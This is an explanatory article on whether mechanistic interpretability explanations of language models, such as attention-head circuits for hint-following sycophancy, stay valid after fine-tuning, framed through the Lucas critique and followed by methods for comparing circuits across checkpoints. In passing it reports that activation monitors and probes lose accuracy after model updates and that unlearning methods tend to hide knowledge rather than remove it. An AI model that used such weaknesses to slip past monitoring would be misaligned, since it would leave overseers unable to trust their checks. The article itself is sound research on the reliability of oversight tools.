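# Do mechanistic explanations of AI models stay valid after fine-tuning and changes of setting?

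## Circuits, features and the ways a model can change

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the internal parts and signals that cause it. Most of its findings come from one checkpoint (a model's weights saved at one point in training) and one kind of input. Developers usually go on to train the model further, compress it or release it to new users who ask different kinds of question, and an explanation that was right before these changes may be wrong afterwards.

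A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to the wrong answer B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced this switch largely to a few attention heads, small components that move information from one place in the text to another. If a researcher finds such heads in one checkpoint and the developer then trains the model further on something else, disabling the same heads may no longer stop the model from following the hint, and a detector built on their signals may no longer work. A related problem in economics is the Lucas critique, the warning that a statistical regularity can break down once the policy behind it changes.

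### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the computation as a running sum. At every layer, an attention block and then an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) take the current vectors as input and add their results back. The running sum is called the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step,

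$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Since everything adds up, a researcher can take the final vector apart and see what each component put in.

Information moves between tokens in the attention blocks. Each block has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. The head then adds a weighted mixture of the values to the stream. In the hint case, some heads put their largest weight on the letter of the option that the user suggested.

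MLP blocks work on each token separately. They contain thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, when the text is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Roughly speaking, heads route information, while MLP blocks transform it and supply stored facts.

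### Circuits and features

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, the model should predict C. An early attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a later head's query matches that information, so the head attends to C and raises the probability of predicting C. In a two-layer model with attention only, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour.

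Circuits in larger models are seldom that complete. Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that it reproduces on its own, by overwriting everything outside the circuit with values from another run. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Any drop in faithfulness after fine-tuning therefore has to be compared with the circuit's faithfulness before fine-tuning, which was already incomplete.

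Circuits describe how parts of a model interact. A feature is a direction or pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that represents something recognisable. Refusal is a well-known example. Adding one direction to the residual stream pushes a chat model towards refusing a request, and subtracting it pushes the model towards complying. The model may also represent refusal in other ways.

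*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a signal inside the model and for the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. The ambiguity causes trouble when training resumes, because a direction may persist while its meaning drifts, or its meaning may move to another direction.

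To find features without choosing them in advance, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A common way of training it minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

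in which the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using too much of the dictionary. For a sense of scale, take activations of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary eight times as large. It has 32,768 entries, and one popular design would describe each activation with only 32 of them. One entry might respond to text about explosives, and researchers label it by reading the passages that activate it most. A crosscoder is a version trained on two or more models at once, so that they share a dictionary and a researcher can see which features belong to only one of them.

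These methods assume that single neurons are too tangled to study directly. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is usually explained by superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for this and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But even if each neuron is understandable on its own, a prediction can depend on a great many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pushes back by measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to preserve their predictions. The share falls with model size, but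 the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The dispute affects how researchers compare checkpoints. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the model's architecture, so neuron 2,760 in layer 28 has an obvious counterpart afterwards, even if its role has changed. A learned dictionary is a separate model fitted to the original before fine-tuning, so it may not fit the fine-tuned version.

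### Reading a signal and testing a cause

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes on cases where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. The most predictive signal was in a small subset of attention heads in the middle layers.

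A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it, or the probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property. Genadi and colleagues therefore also pushed the activations along the directions their probes had found, and the model reversed itself less often. This intervention supports a causal reading that probing alone would not.

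Activation patching is the most common causal test. The researcher replaces an internal activation with one from another run, or from another model, and measures the change in output. If $M$ is a score such as the model's preference for the correct answer, the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement. For the hint, the recipe is to run the question once without "I think the answer is B" and store a head's output at the last token, then run it with the hint and overwrite that head's output with the stored one. If the model goes back to the right answer, the head was carrying some of the hint's influence. In three models, Gupta and colleagues reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers by patching eight heads together, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.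 This is strong evidence about those weights on those questions. Patching has nothing to say about weights that don't exist yet.

### How developers train and update a model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but is an erratic assistant.

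Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model further on example outputs, typically good answers to questions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Tulu-3, an open pipeline built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model, applies all three in that order. It begins with about 939,000 SFT examples and ends with RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its developers released the intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can test the same circuit after each stage. This is why research on this question often uses such pipelines.

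Developers also update models in ways that need fewer computing resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training few numbers can still produce a large change in behaviour. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in four bits each instead of sixteen. It introduces rounding error but no new examples or rewards, so there is less reason to expect it to reorganise a mechanism. QLoRA combines the two methods by training a LoRA addition on top of a quantized model.

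### Three kinds of change

Further training, whether by SFT, DPO, RL or LoRA, is the most obvious reason a finding might stop holding. Training can change what a component does without changing its weights. An attention head takes its input from earlier layers, so if training changes those layers, the head may attend to different tokens.

The inputs can also change while the weights stay the same. Someone who found the hint-following heads on multiple-choice questions may want to know whether the finding holds for essays, or for a conversation in another language. The model is still the same function, but it may process the new inputs using different parts. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit checked on curated test cases may compute something different or incomplete on other inputs, and that such failures tend to be silent. For example, a steering vector, which is a direction added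 to the activations to control behaviour, produces no error message when it stops working.

In the third kind of change, someone uses the finding to train or edit the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular version of this, in which a developer locates the circuit for a task and trains only that circuit, freezing the rest of the model. Suppose components B1 and B2 perform the task now, but unrestricted training would have moved it to A1 and A2. Training only B1 and B2 rules out that solution, even though the explanation was accurate when the researcher made it.

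The kind of further training depends on how the training uses an earlier finding, not on whether the study includes a known circuit. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines training methods meant to stop models from following hints. It uses the known hint-following circuit only to measure the outcome, so this is further training of the first kind.

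### Four claims inside one explanation

"The explanation still holds" can mean several things. For the hint-following heads, it could mean any of these:

1. The same components matter. Patching those heads still brings back the correct answer.
2. The same algorithm runs. The model still arrives at B by picking up the suggested letter and passing it on to the answer.
3. The same information is readable. A probe can still tell from the activations whether the model is about to give way.
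4. The same prediction of behaviour comes true. The model still follows hints in the situations where the explanation implied that it would.

The components in a circuit and the job they do can change independently. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that the same heads take part in different tasks but add task-specific directions to the residual stream. Pandey compared tasks rather than training stages, but after fine-tuning, too, finding the same heads doesn't establish that they are doing the same job. Barez and colleagues describe work on pre-training in which the components that carry out an algorithm change while the algorithm persists. In that case, the mechanism has survived at the level of the algorithm but not at the level of individual heads. Williams and colleagues argue that no single level of description is privileged, so a researcher has to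 state which level a claim is about.

Readability also needs care, because it depends on the probe used. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes, trained on the original model, on fine-tuned versions of it and found that they performed worse. Refitting the probes to the new activations recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there, but in a different direction from the one the old probes used. A frozen probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost information.

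A model's behaviour can mislead us about what has changed inside it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied "unlearning", further training that is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead. Someone who looked only at the model's answers would have thought the knowledge was gone. Barez and colleagues also write that "stability of a capability does not imply stability of its implementation", so a model that goes on giving exactly the same answers may be producing them in a new way.

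## The Lucas critique and how it applies to trained networks

For much of the 1960s, unemployment in the United States tended to be low when inflation was high. Economists called this pattern the Phillips curve, and many took it for a trade-off in which a government could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. The pattern later broke down, with inflation reaching 12% in December 1974 and unemployment reaching 9% a month later (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, 2015). Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives the Phillips curve as a classic example of a regression that economists wrongly read as a structural trade-off.

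In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect such failures. People adapt their decisions to the policy they live under, so an equation that summarises those decisions partly describes the policy and changes when the policy does.

### Why a new policy changes the old equations

The large economic models of the time had roughly the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

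where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the government's policy settings, $\varepsilon$ random shocks and $\theta$ a list of fixed numbers that economists estimated from past data. To find out what a new policy would do, they put different values of $x$ into the model and left $\theta$ alone.

Lucas objected to leaving $\theta$ alone. The numbers in $\theta$ summarise what households and firms do, for example how much of an extra dollar a household spends. A household can't settle that without some view of its future income, and a firm can't decide whether to buy a machine without some view of future prices and taxes. These views come from experience of how policy behaves. A government that changes its policy therefore gives people a reason to revise their expectations, and with them their decisions, and $\theta$ moves. Lucas wrote the corrected model as

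$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F\big(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t\big),$$

where $\lambda$ describes the policy rule and $\eta$ is random variation in how the government applies it. A change in $\lambda$ affects the economy directly, through $x$, and also indirectly, through $\theta(\lambda)$. The usual simulations included only the direct effect.

An economist with unlimited data could estimate $\theta$ exactly and still mispredict the effects of a new policy, because the estimate describes the old regime. Economists call this kind of relation reduced-form, meaning that it holds under one regime and may change when the regime does. A structural relation stays the same under a specified class of changes.

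Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well over a few quarters. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusted them whenever the errors ran in one direction, which is a sensible way to track a drifting $\theta$. People usually adapt slowly, so the drift is usually slow. But a good forecasting record under one policy is no evidence that the model can be used to evaluate another. Behavior can also change suddenly. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income because they don't expect the loss to last.

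### A worked example with inflation

The following example simplifies one from the same paper and uses round numbers. Suppose that output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, depends only on how far inflation $\pi_t$ exceeds what people expected:

$$y_t = b\,(\pi_t - \pi^e_t).$$

The reasoning is that sellers who see the price of their own product rise can't tell at first whether demand for it has risen or all prices have risen. They produce more in case demand is the cause. If they expected all prices to rise, they have no reason to produce more.

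Under the current policy, inflation averages zero and a fraction $r$ of each year's inflation carries over into the next, so $\pi_t = r\pi_{t-1} + e_t$, where $e_t$ is random. People have learned this and expect $r\pi_{t-1}$. Substituting gives

$$y_t = b\,\pi_t - br\,\pi_{t-1}.$$

Suppose an economist regresses output on this year's and last year's inflation without considering expectations. The coefficients will be $b$ and $-br$. With $b = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, they are 0.5 and −0.1, and the fit is perfect. If the government then asks what steady inflation of 10% would do, the regression predicts a lasting 4% gain in output ($0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 4$).

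For a while the forecast comes true. People still expect a fifth of last year's inflation, so they expect 2% when inflation is 10%, and output rises by $0.5 \times (10 - 2) = 4$. But their expectations are now eight points too low every year. Once they expect 10%, the gain is $0.5 \times (10 - 10) = 0$.

If the economist runs the regression again under the new policy, with inflation varying randomly around 10%, the result is $y_t = 0.5\,\pi_t - 5$. The equation now has a constant and no term for last year's inflation, and only $b$ is unchanged.

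Even $b$ changes under some policies. In Lucas's fuller version, $b$ is the strength of sellers' response to a rise in the relative price of their own product, multiplied by the share $\tau^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$. Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If a new policy makes the general price level less predictable, sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less. Starting from $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$, tripling $\sigma^2$ cuts the share from a half to a quarter and $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25. So $b$ is structural for changes in average inflation or its persistence, but reduced-form for changes in its volatility.

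The effect of an intervention can depend on the regime in the same way. Economists had estimated how much a tax credit for new equipment increases investment, assuming that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. Lucas worked out the response to a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. Firms would hurry to buy before it ended, and investment would jump by about four and a half times as much as with a permanent credit. Only the firms' expectations about the credit differ between the two cases.

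### The same problem in a fitted model

No one in the next example has expectations. Ridge regression is a standard method that chooses weights to make the squared error small while also paying a penalty for large weights. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean zero and variance one, and let the target be $x_1$ itself, so that the second input is irrelevant to the task. With a penalty of 1, the method minimises

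$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2\big] + w_1^2 + w_2^2.$$

If the correlation between the inputs is $\rho$, the solution is

$$w_1 = \frac{2-\rho^2}{4-\rho^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\rho}{4-\rho^2}.$$

When the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the weights are about 0.37 and 0.28. The second input is nearly a copy of the first, and the method penalizes two moderate weights less than one large one, so it gives weight to both. When the correlation is zero, the weights are 0.5 and 0.

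An interpretability researcher who examined the first of these models could report that it uses input two. The report would be correct and would pass a causal test, since setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output by 0.28 times the value that $x_2$ had. But it would no longer hold if the model were retrained on uncorrelated inputs, because it depended on a correlation in the training data. The target, the objective and the formula above would carry over. The formula gives the weights for any correlation, so it serves as $\theta(\lambda)$.

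The hint-following heads that Gupta and colleagues found could be an example of this. If the user's suggestion was usually right in the training data, or if training rewarded agreement, copying the suggested letter was an easy way to score well, much like putting weight on input two. Training on data where suggestions carry no information would remove that advantage.

Carrying the critique over to the inside of a network is an argument by analogy, with these counterparts:

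| In the economy | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| People's decision rules | The weights, and the circuits and features that result from them |
| People working out a new best rule | Further training |
| The policy in force | The training objective and training data |
| An equation estimated under the old policy | An explanation found in one checkpoint |
| Tastes and technology | Perhaps the architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the task |

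The last row is the weakest, because economists have at least a conventional list of things that policy is supposed to leave unchanged, and interpretability researchers have no agreed equivalent.

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over economists, who saw only the results of people's decisions and had to infer the rules behind them. Researchers can inspect a network's parts and intervene on them, which guards against mistaking a correlation for a cause. This access doesn't protect against the Lucas critique, though, because fine-tuning can replace even a correctly identified rule.

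### Where the analogy is weaker

Lucas's households work out the best rule for the new policy, whereas networks gradually adjust the rule they already have. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from the old weights and changes each one by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. In the ridge example, suppose the correlation drops from 0.9 to zero and training continues with a step size of 0.01. Each step then shrinks the weight on input two by 4%. The weight falls from 0.28 to 0.19 after ten steps and takes about a hundred to get close to zero. A short fine-tuning run would therefore leave most of the old mechanism in place, even though it no longer helps lower the loss.

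The weight on input two can also stay permanently. If the new data always have $x_2 = 0$ and the developer drops the penalty, the weight has no effect on the loss, so training leaves it at 0.28. It affects the output again as soon as $x_2$ is nonzero. Something similar may happen when a developer fine-tunes a chat model on medical questions that contain no hints, although the parts of a real network share so many weights that training on one task often disrupts others.

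A large network can usually do a task equally well with many settings of its weights. The setting it reaches depends on where training started and how long it ran, as well as on the new objective and data. In the ridge example a formula gives the new weights, but for a language model the only reliable way to find them is usually to run the training. The critique therefore gives a reason to expect that retraining may change an old mechanism, but is much less useful for predicting how much.

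Another, less damaging difference is that networks lack foresight. People can react to a policy as soon as the government announces it, while a network's weights change only when training updates them in response to examples it has already processed. But the argument requires only that the rule depend on the regime and that something refit the rule when the regime changes. Gradient descent on new data does this, though later than an alert household would. Developers also know the new objective and can inspect the new data, while economists rarely have comparable information. Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable only when they and the observer share a view of the policy, and that no one could forecast the effects of a string of unexplained policy decisions.

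A network whose weights stay fixed doesn't re-optimise at all. If the correlation drops to zero and nobody retrains the ridge model, its mean squared error triples, from 0.15 to 0.47, and yet the statement that it uses input two with a weight of 0.28 is as true as before. (Retraining would bring the error down to 0.25.)

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, restates the critique for a case of this kind. A world model is a network that predicts the next state of its environment, and the environments here are DSGE models, simulated economies that economists build from assumptions about how households and firms plan ahead. If $a_\psi(x)$ is what the policy rule $\psi$ prescribes in state $x$, the economy's law of motion is

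$$\Gamma_\psi(x, \varepsilon) = G\big(x, a_\psi(x), \varepsilon\big).$$

A world model that has learned $G$ separately can handle a new policy by swapping in the new rule. One that has learned only the combined map $\Gamma_\psi$ will be wrong by the difference between the combined maps under the old and new policies. Xu adds that the swap is exact only for quantities already fixed when the period begins. Quantities that depend on expectations, as many prices do, shift with the whole future course of policy, so predicting them requires solving the model of the economy again.

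Xu trained several kinds of network under one policy rule and tested them under another. The size of the failure varied widely. In a simple economy where the government changed its spending rule, a transformer's normalised error was 2.9, compared with less than 0.1 under the original rule. In an economy where the central bank became tougher on inflation, it was 0.19. The new spending rule moved the economy into states that the training data didn't contain, while the tougher central bank kept it within a smaller part of the range the data covered. Training on simulated data from many policies cut the transformer's error in the spending case from 2.9 to 0.3. The range of those policies included the test policy, so the improvement is not evidence that the network could extrapolate.

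Xu's networks play the role of the economist who fitted an equation, and the simulated households re-optimise outside the network. In the analogy with circuits and features, the network plays the role of the households. These two roles are easy to confuse, but only the second concerns what happens inside a model when training resumes.

### Which changes the critique covers

Applied strictly, the critique covers all further training, because training refits the weights to a new objective or new data. It doesn't cover quantization, which doesn't refit the weights, or new inputs to unchanged weights. An explanation may well fail on new inputs, but that is because the researcher tested it on too narrow a range of cases.

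The critique applies especially strongly when a developer uses a finding to guide training, for instance by penalising a feature linked to deception. This is closest to the original case, in which a government tried to exploit the Phillips curve. It is also related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. Editing a weight by hand is different because the rest of the network does not adjust to the edit unless training follows.

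### How much the critique matters in economics

Few economists dispute the logic, but they have argued for decades about the size of the effect. Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that Ragnar Frisch had raised much the same problem at the beginnings of econometrics. They also collected replies from the model builders Lucas had criticised. Lawrence Klein, one of the main targets, wanted to study how people actually form expectations instead of assuming that they do it well. Others doubted that shifting expectations explained what happened to the economy in the 1970s. Sergi, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, describes a split by the early 1980s between a "theoretical" and an "empirical" reading of the critique. On the empirical reading, economists have to measure whether a given policy change breaks a given equation.

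Early empirical studies found little support for the Lucas critique. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They illustrated this with British data on how much money people choose to hold, testing for super exogeneity, which roughly means that an equation's coefficients stay constant while the process behind its inputs changes. They interpreted the result as a refutation of the critique. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found some support, but none after discounting studies with doubtful models.

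One explanation is that the effect is real but small. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy in which people look ahead, so the critique was true by construction. The simulated central bank then changed its rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve seems to have over the previous few decades. Ordinary equations without expectations, fitted to the simulated data, hardly changed.

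Rudebusch suggests that such stability may arise because the change in policy is small or because the coefficients depend only weakly on policy. How strongly they depended on policy differed a good deal between setups. In the most forward-looking version of a simple model, one coefficient varied by 0.28 across three policy rules, and by 0.42 when output was twice as sensitive to interest rates.

Both reasons have counterparts in the ridge example. If the correlation between the inputs falls from 0.9 to 0.8 instead of to zero, the weight on input two falls only from 0.28 to 0.24. If the penalty is 0.01 instead of 1, that weight starts at about 0.04, so even a complete loss of correlation changes little.

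The other explanation is that the tests were too weak to detect the effect. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique mattered and concluded that the super exogeneity test can't detect it in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, measured how often the tests miss by simulating a change in the central bank's rule 20,000 times, each with 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the standard test for a break detected one in the output equation in 3% of runs, which is no better than chance, and in the inflation equation in 9%.

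The cause was that the policy change more than halved the typical error in both equations, while the standard test assumes that the size of the errors stays the same. A corrected test found the break in 17% of runs for output and 45% for inflation. With 150 quarters on each side of the break, the inflation figure rose to 78%, while the output figure fell to 12%. Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in the output or inflation equations. The corrected test found breaks in both and in the central bank's rule, and further tests dated all three to the early 1980s.

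This is a serious problem for the earlier null results, though it doesn't show that the breaks were large enough to matter for every policy decision. Economists responded to Lucas by building models from households' and firms' planning problems, but Lubik and Surico raise the possibility that parts of those models shift with policy too.

Marcellino and Salmon (2001), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, challenge the theory behind the critique instead. They argue that if people are as rational as Lucas assumed, they already know that governments change policy, and their decision rules account for this, so they don't need new ones when policy changes. People might also choose rules that are robust in the control-engineering sense, meaning that they perform acceptably across a class of disturbances, and keep those rules under a new policy.

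The counterpart in a network would be a mechanism that is useful under many objectives. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, is a plausible candidate, because copying from earlier in the text helps with answering questions and writing code as well as predicting web pages. A mechanism that exploits a peculiarity of one dataset would be much less likely to survive training on different data.

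### What a small effect would mean for networks

The economic evidence can't provide a default estimate of how much a circuit will change. The Federal Reserve adjusted how strongly it responded to inflation, whereas a developer may replace next-word prediction with rewards for correct answers. That looks like a much larger change of regime, so circuits might change more than the economic relationships did. But fine-tuning is usually short compared with pre-training and starts from weights that already work, which could limit the change. Which effect is larger probably differs from one mechanism to another.

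Rudebusch's two reasons suggest that an explanation is most at risk when the new training changes a factor that made the mechanism useful, and the mechanism depended heavily on that factor. For the hint-following heads, that would be training in which users' suggestions are often wrong. A LoRA run that teaches the model a new output format should matter less, unless it interferes with the same heads.

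A finding that a circuit hardly changed is only as informative as the test is sensitive to change. Interpretability researchers can check that sensitivity much more easily than macroeconomists can. Lubik and Surico had only one American history to work with and had to simulate alternatives. An interpretability researcher with an open model can repeat the fine-tuning from different random seeds, or deliberately alter a mechanism and check whether the test detects the change.

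## How to test whether an explanation carries over

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model in which researchers have found the attention heads it uses to follow a user's hint. To check whether the finding still holds, the researchers can extract the circuit again and compare it with the old one, run the old circuit inside the new model, swap activations or weights between the two checkpoints, or apply an old probe to the new activations. These tests measure different things, and their results can disagree.

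### Finding the circuit again

The most direct test starts from two checkpoints, a set of prompts and an extraction method, and produces two circuits. The method scores each component, or each connection between components (an edge), by how much overwriting it changes the output, and keeps those with the largest effects. If $A$ is the old circuit and $B$ the new one, the usual measures of overlap are

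$$R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Retention, $R$, is the share of the old circuit that survives. The Jaccard index, $J$, also falls when the new circuit gains parts.

Neither number means much alone. Take a model with 500 attention heads, in which the circuit has 250 heads before fine-tuning and 250 after, with 150 in common. Retention is 60%. But two random sets of 250 heads would share 125 on average, so chance alone gives 50%. The researchers also need to know how well the method reproduces its own result. If two extractions from the same checkpoint, on fresh samples of prompts, share only 70%, then about 70% is the most they could expect even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The adjusted retention places the result between these two baselines:

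$$R_{\text{adj}} = \frac{R - R_{\text{chance}}}{R_{\text{repeat}} - R_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{60 - 50}{70 - 50} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

An overlap of 150 heads is unlikely to be due to chance, since random sets would usually share between about 114 and 136. The adjusted figure is less certain because it depends heavily on the repeat baseline. It would be 0.67 with a baseline of 65% and 0.4 with a baseline of 75%. The adjusted figure also doesn't mean that half the heads still perform their original function.

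Circuits made of edges are usually much sparser, so the chance baseline is tiny. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives the chance Jaccard index of two random circuits as $k/(2E-k)$, where $k$ is the number of edges in each circuit and $E$ is the number in the model. GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, has 32,491 edges in this scheme, so two random 200-edge circuits would overlap by about 0.3%. Almost any real result beats that, so the repeat baseline is a more useful comparison.

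Random circuits should also have the same mix of components as real ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that MLP blocks were about 4% of the components in one Llama model but up to 41% of those in a circuit. Under one extraction method, circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56, and disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as disabling its own. A circuit like this could survive fine-tuning simply because the model needs those components for everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that few neurons recurred.

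### How much extraction varies

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the repeat baseline for the induction circuit, which copies repeated sequences, in five models from Pythia, an open family of language models. Repeated extractions on the same kind of input had a Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.39 in the largest (1.4 billion). An overlap of 0.37 after fine-tuning the largest model would therefore not show that most of the circuit had gone.

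Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts 100 times for each of three tasks in three small models. They got an average of 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Some of the variation comes from the models themselves. Even when they computed each edge's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Estimating the effects from gradients, a popular shortcut, often pushed the standard deviation above the mean.

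Better scoring helps with this noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how a standard method weights its gradients, and the circuits from repeated runs overlapped at least as much as before. But they also found that GPT-2 small used almost disjoint circuits for two groups of sentence templates in the same grammar task, a difference that no scoring method would remove. Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording, with an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, possibly because they averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Either way, a comparison of checkpoints should use the same templates for both.

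The choice of method can matter even more. Li and Subramani's two extraction methods gave results for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between one method's results for different tasks. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, changing the settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with three edges in common.

Mahale reports the most extreme figures, from a test of 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published code. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. About half the combinations produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones.

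These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.1% with a 10,000-edge one. About 18% of the pairs have exactly those sizes. Among circuits of equal size, Mahale found disagreement about the main layers in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. A 27% disagreement rate is still high for one small model on a standard task. Anyone who changes the extraction settings between checkpoints can't tell whether a difference comes from fine-tuning or from the settings.

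### Whether there is one circuit to find

More data can't single out a circuit if several fit the behaviour equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched the network for places that matched them under intervention, and found 159 perfect matches.

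Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, though still many. XOR is much simpler than language, but in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They extracted one circuit for the Mary and John task, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each got every answer right on its own. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%.

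Chen, Jin and colleagues call this close to chance, although random circuits of those sizes would share about 46 edges. The penalty was also designed to reduce the overlap, so their runs without it are more informative for comparing checkpoints. In twenty such runs, the circuits averaged 987 edges, and 20 edges appeared in all of them. Chance would give none, so the circuits do have a shared core, but it is a small part of any one circuit.

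Redundancy is one reason for this. If either of two heads is enough for the behaviour, removing one changes little, and an extraction method may keep whichever scores slightly higher. After fine-tuning, a tiny change in the scores could make the method select the other head. Chen, Jin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy among three edges in GPT-2. Removing any one left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two cut it to about 31%.

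Cut-offs cause a similar problem. If a method keeps only edges whose effect exceeds 0.05, an edge that falls from 0.051 to 0.049 counts as lost. One alternative is circuit distance, which adds up the changes in effect across all edges.

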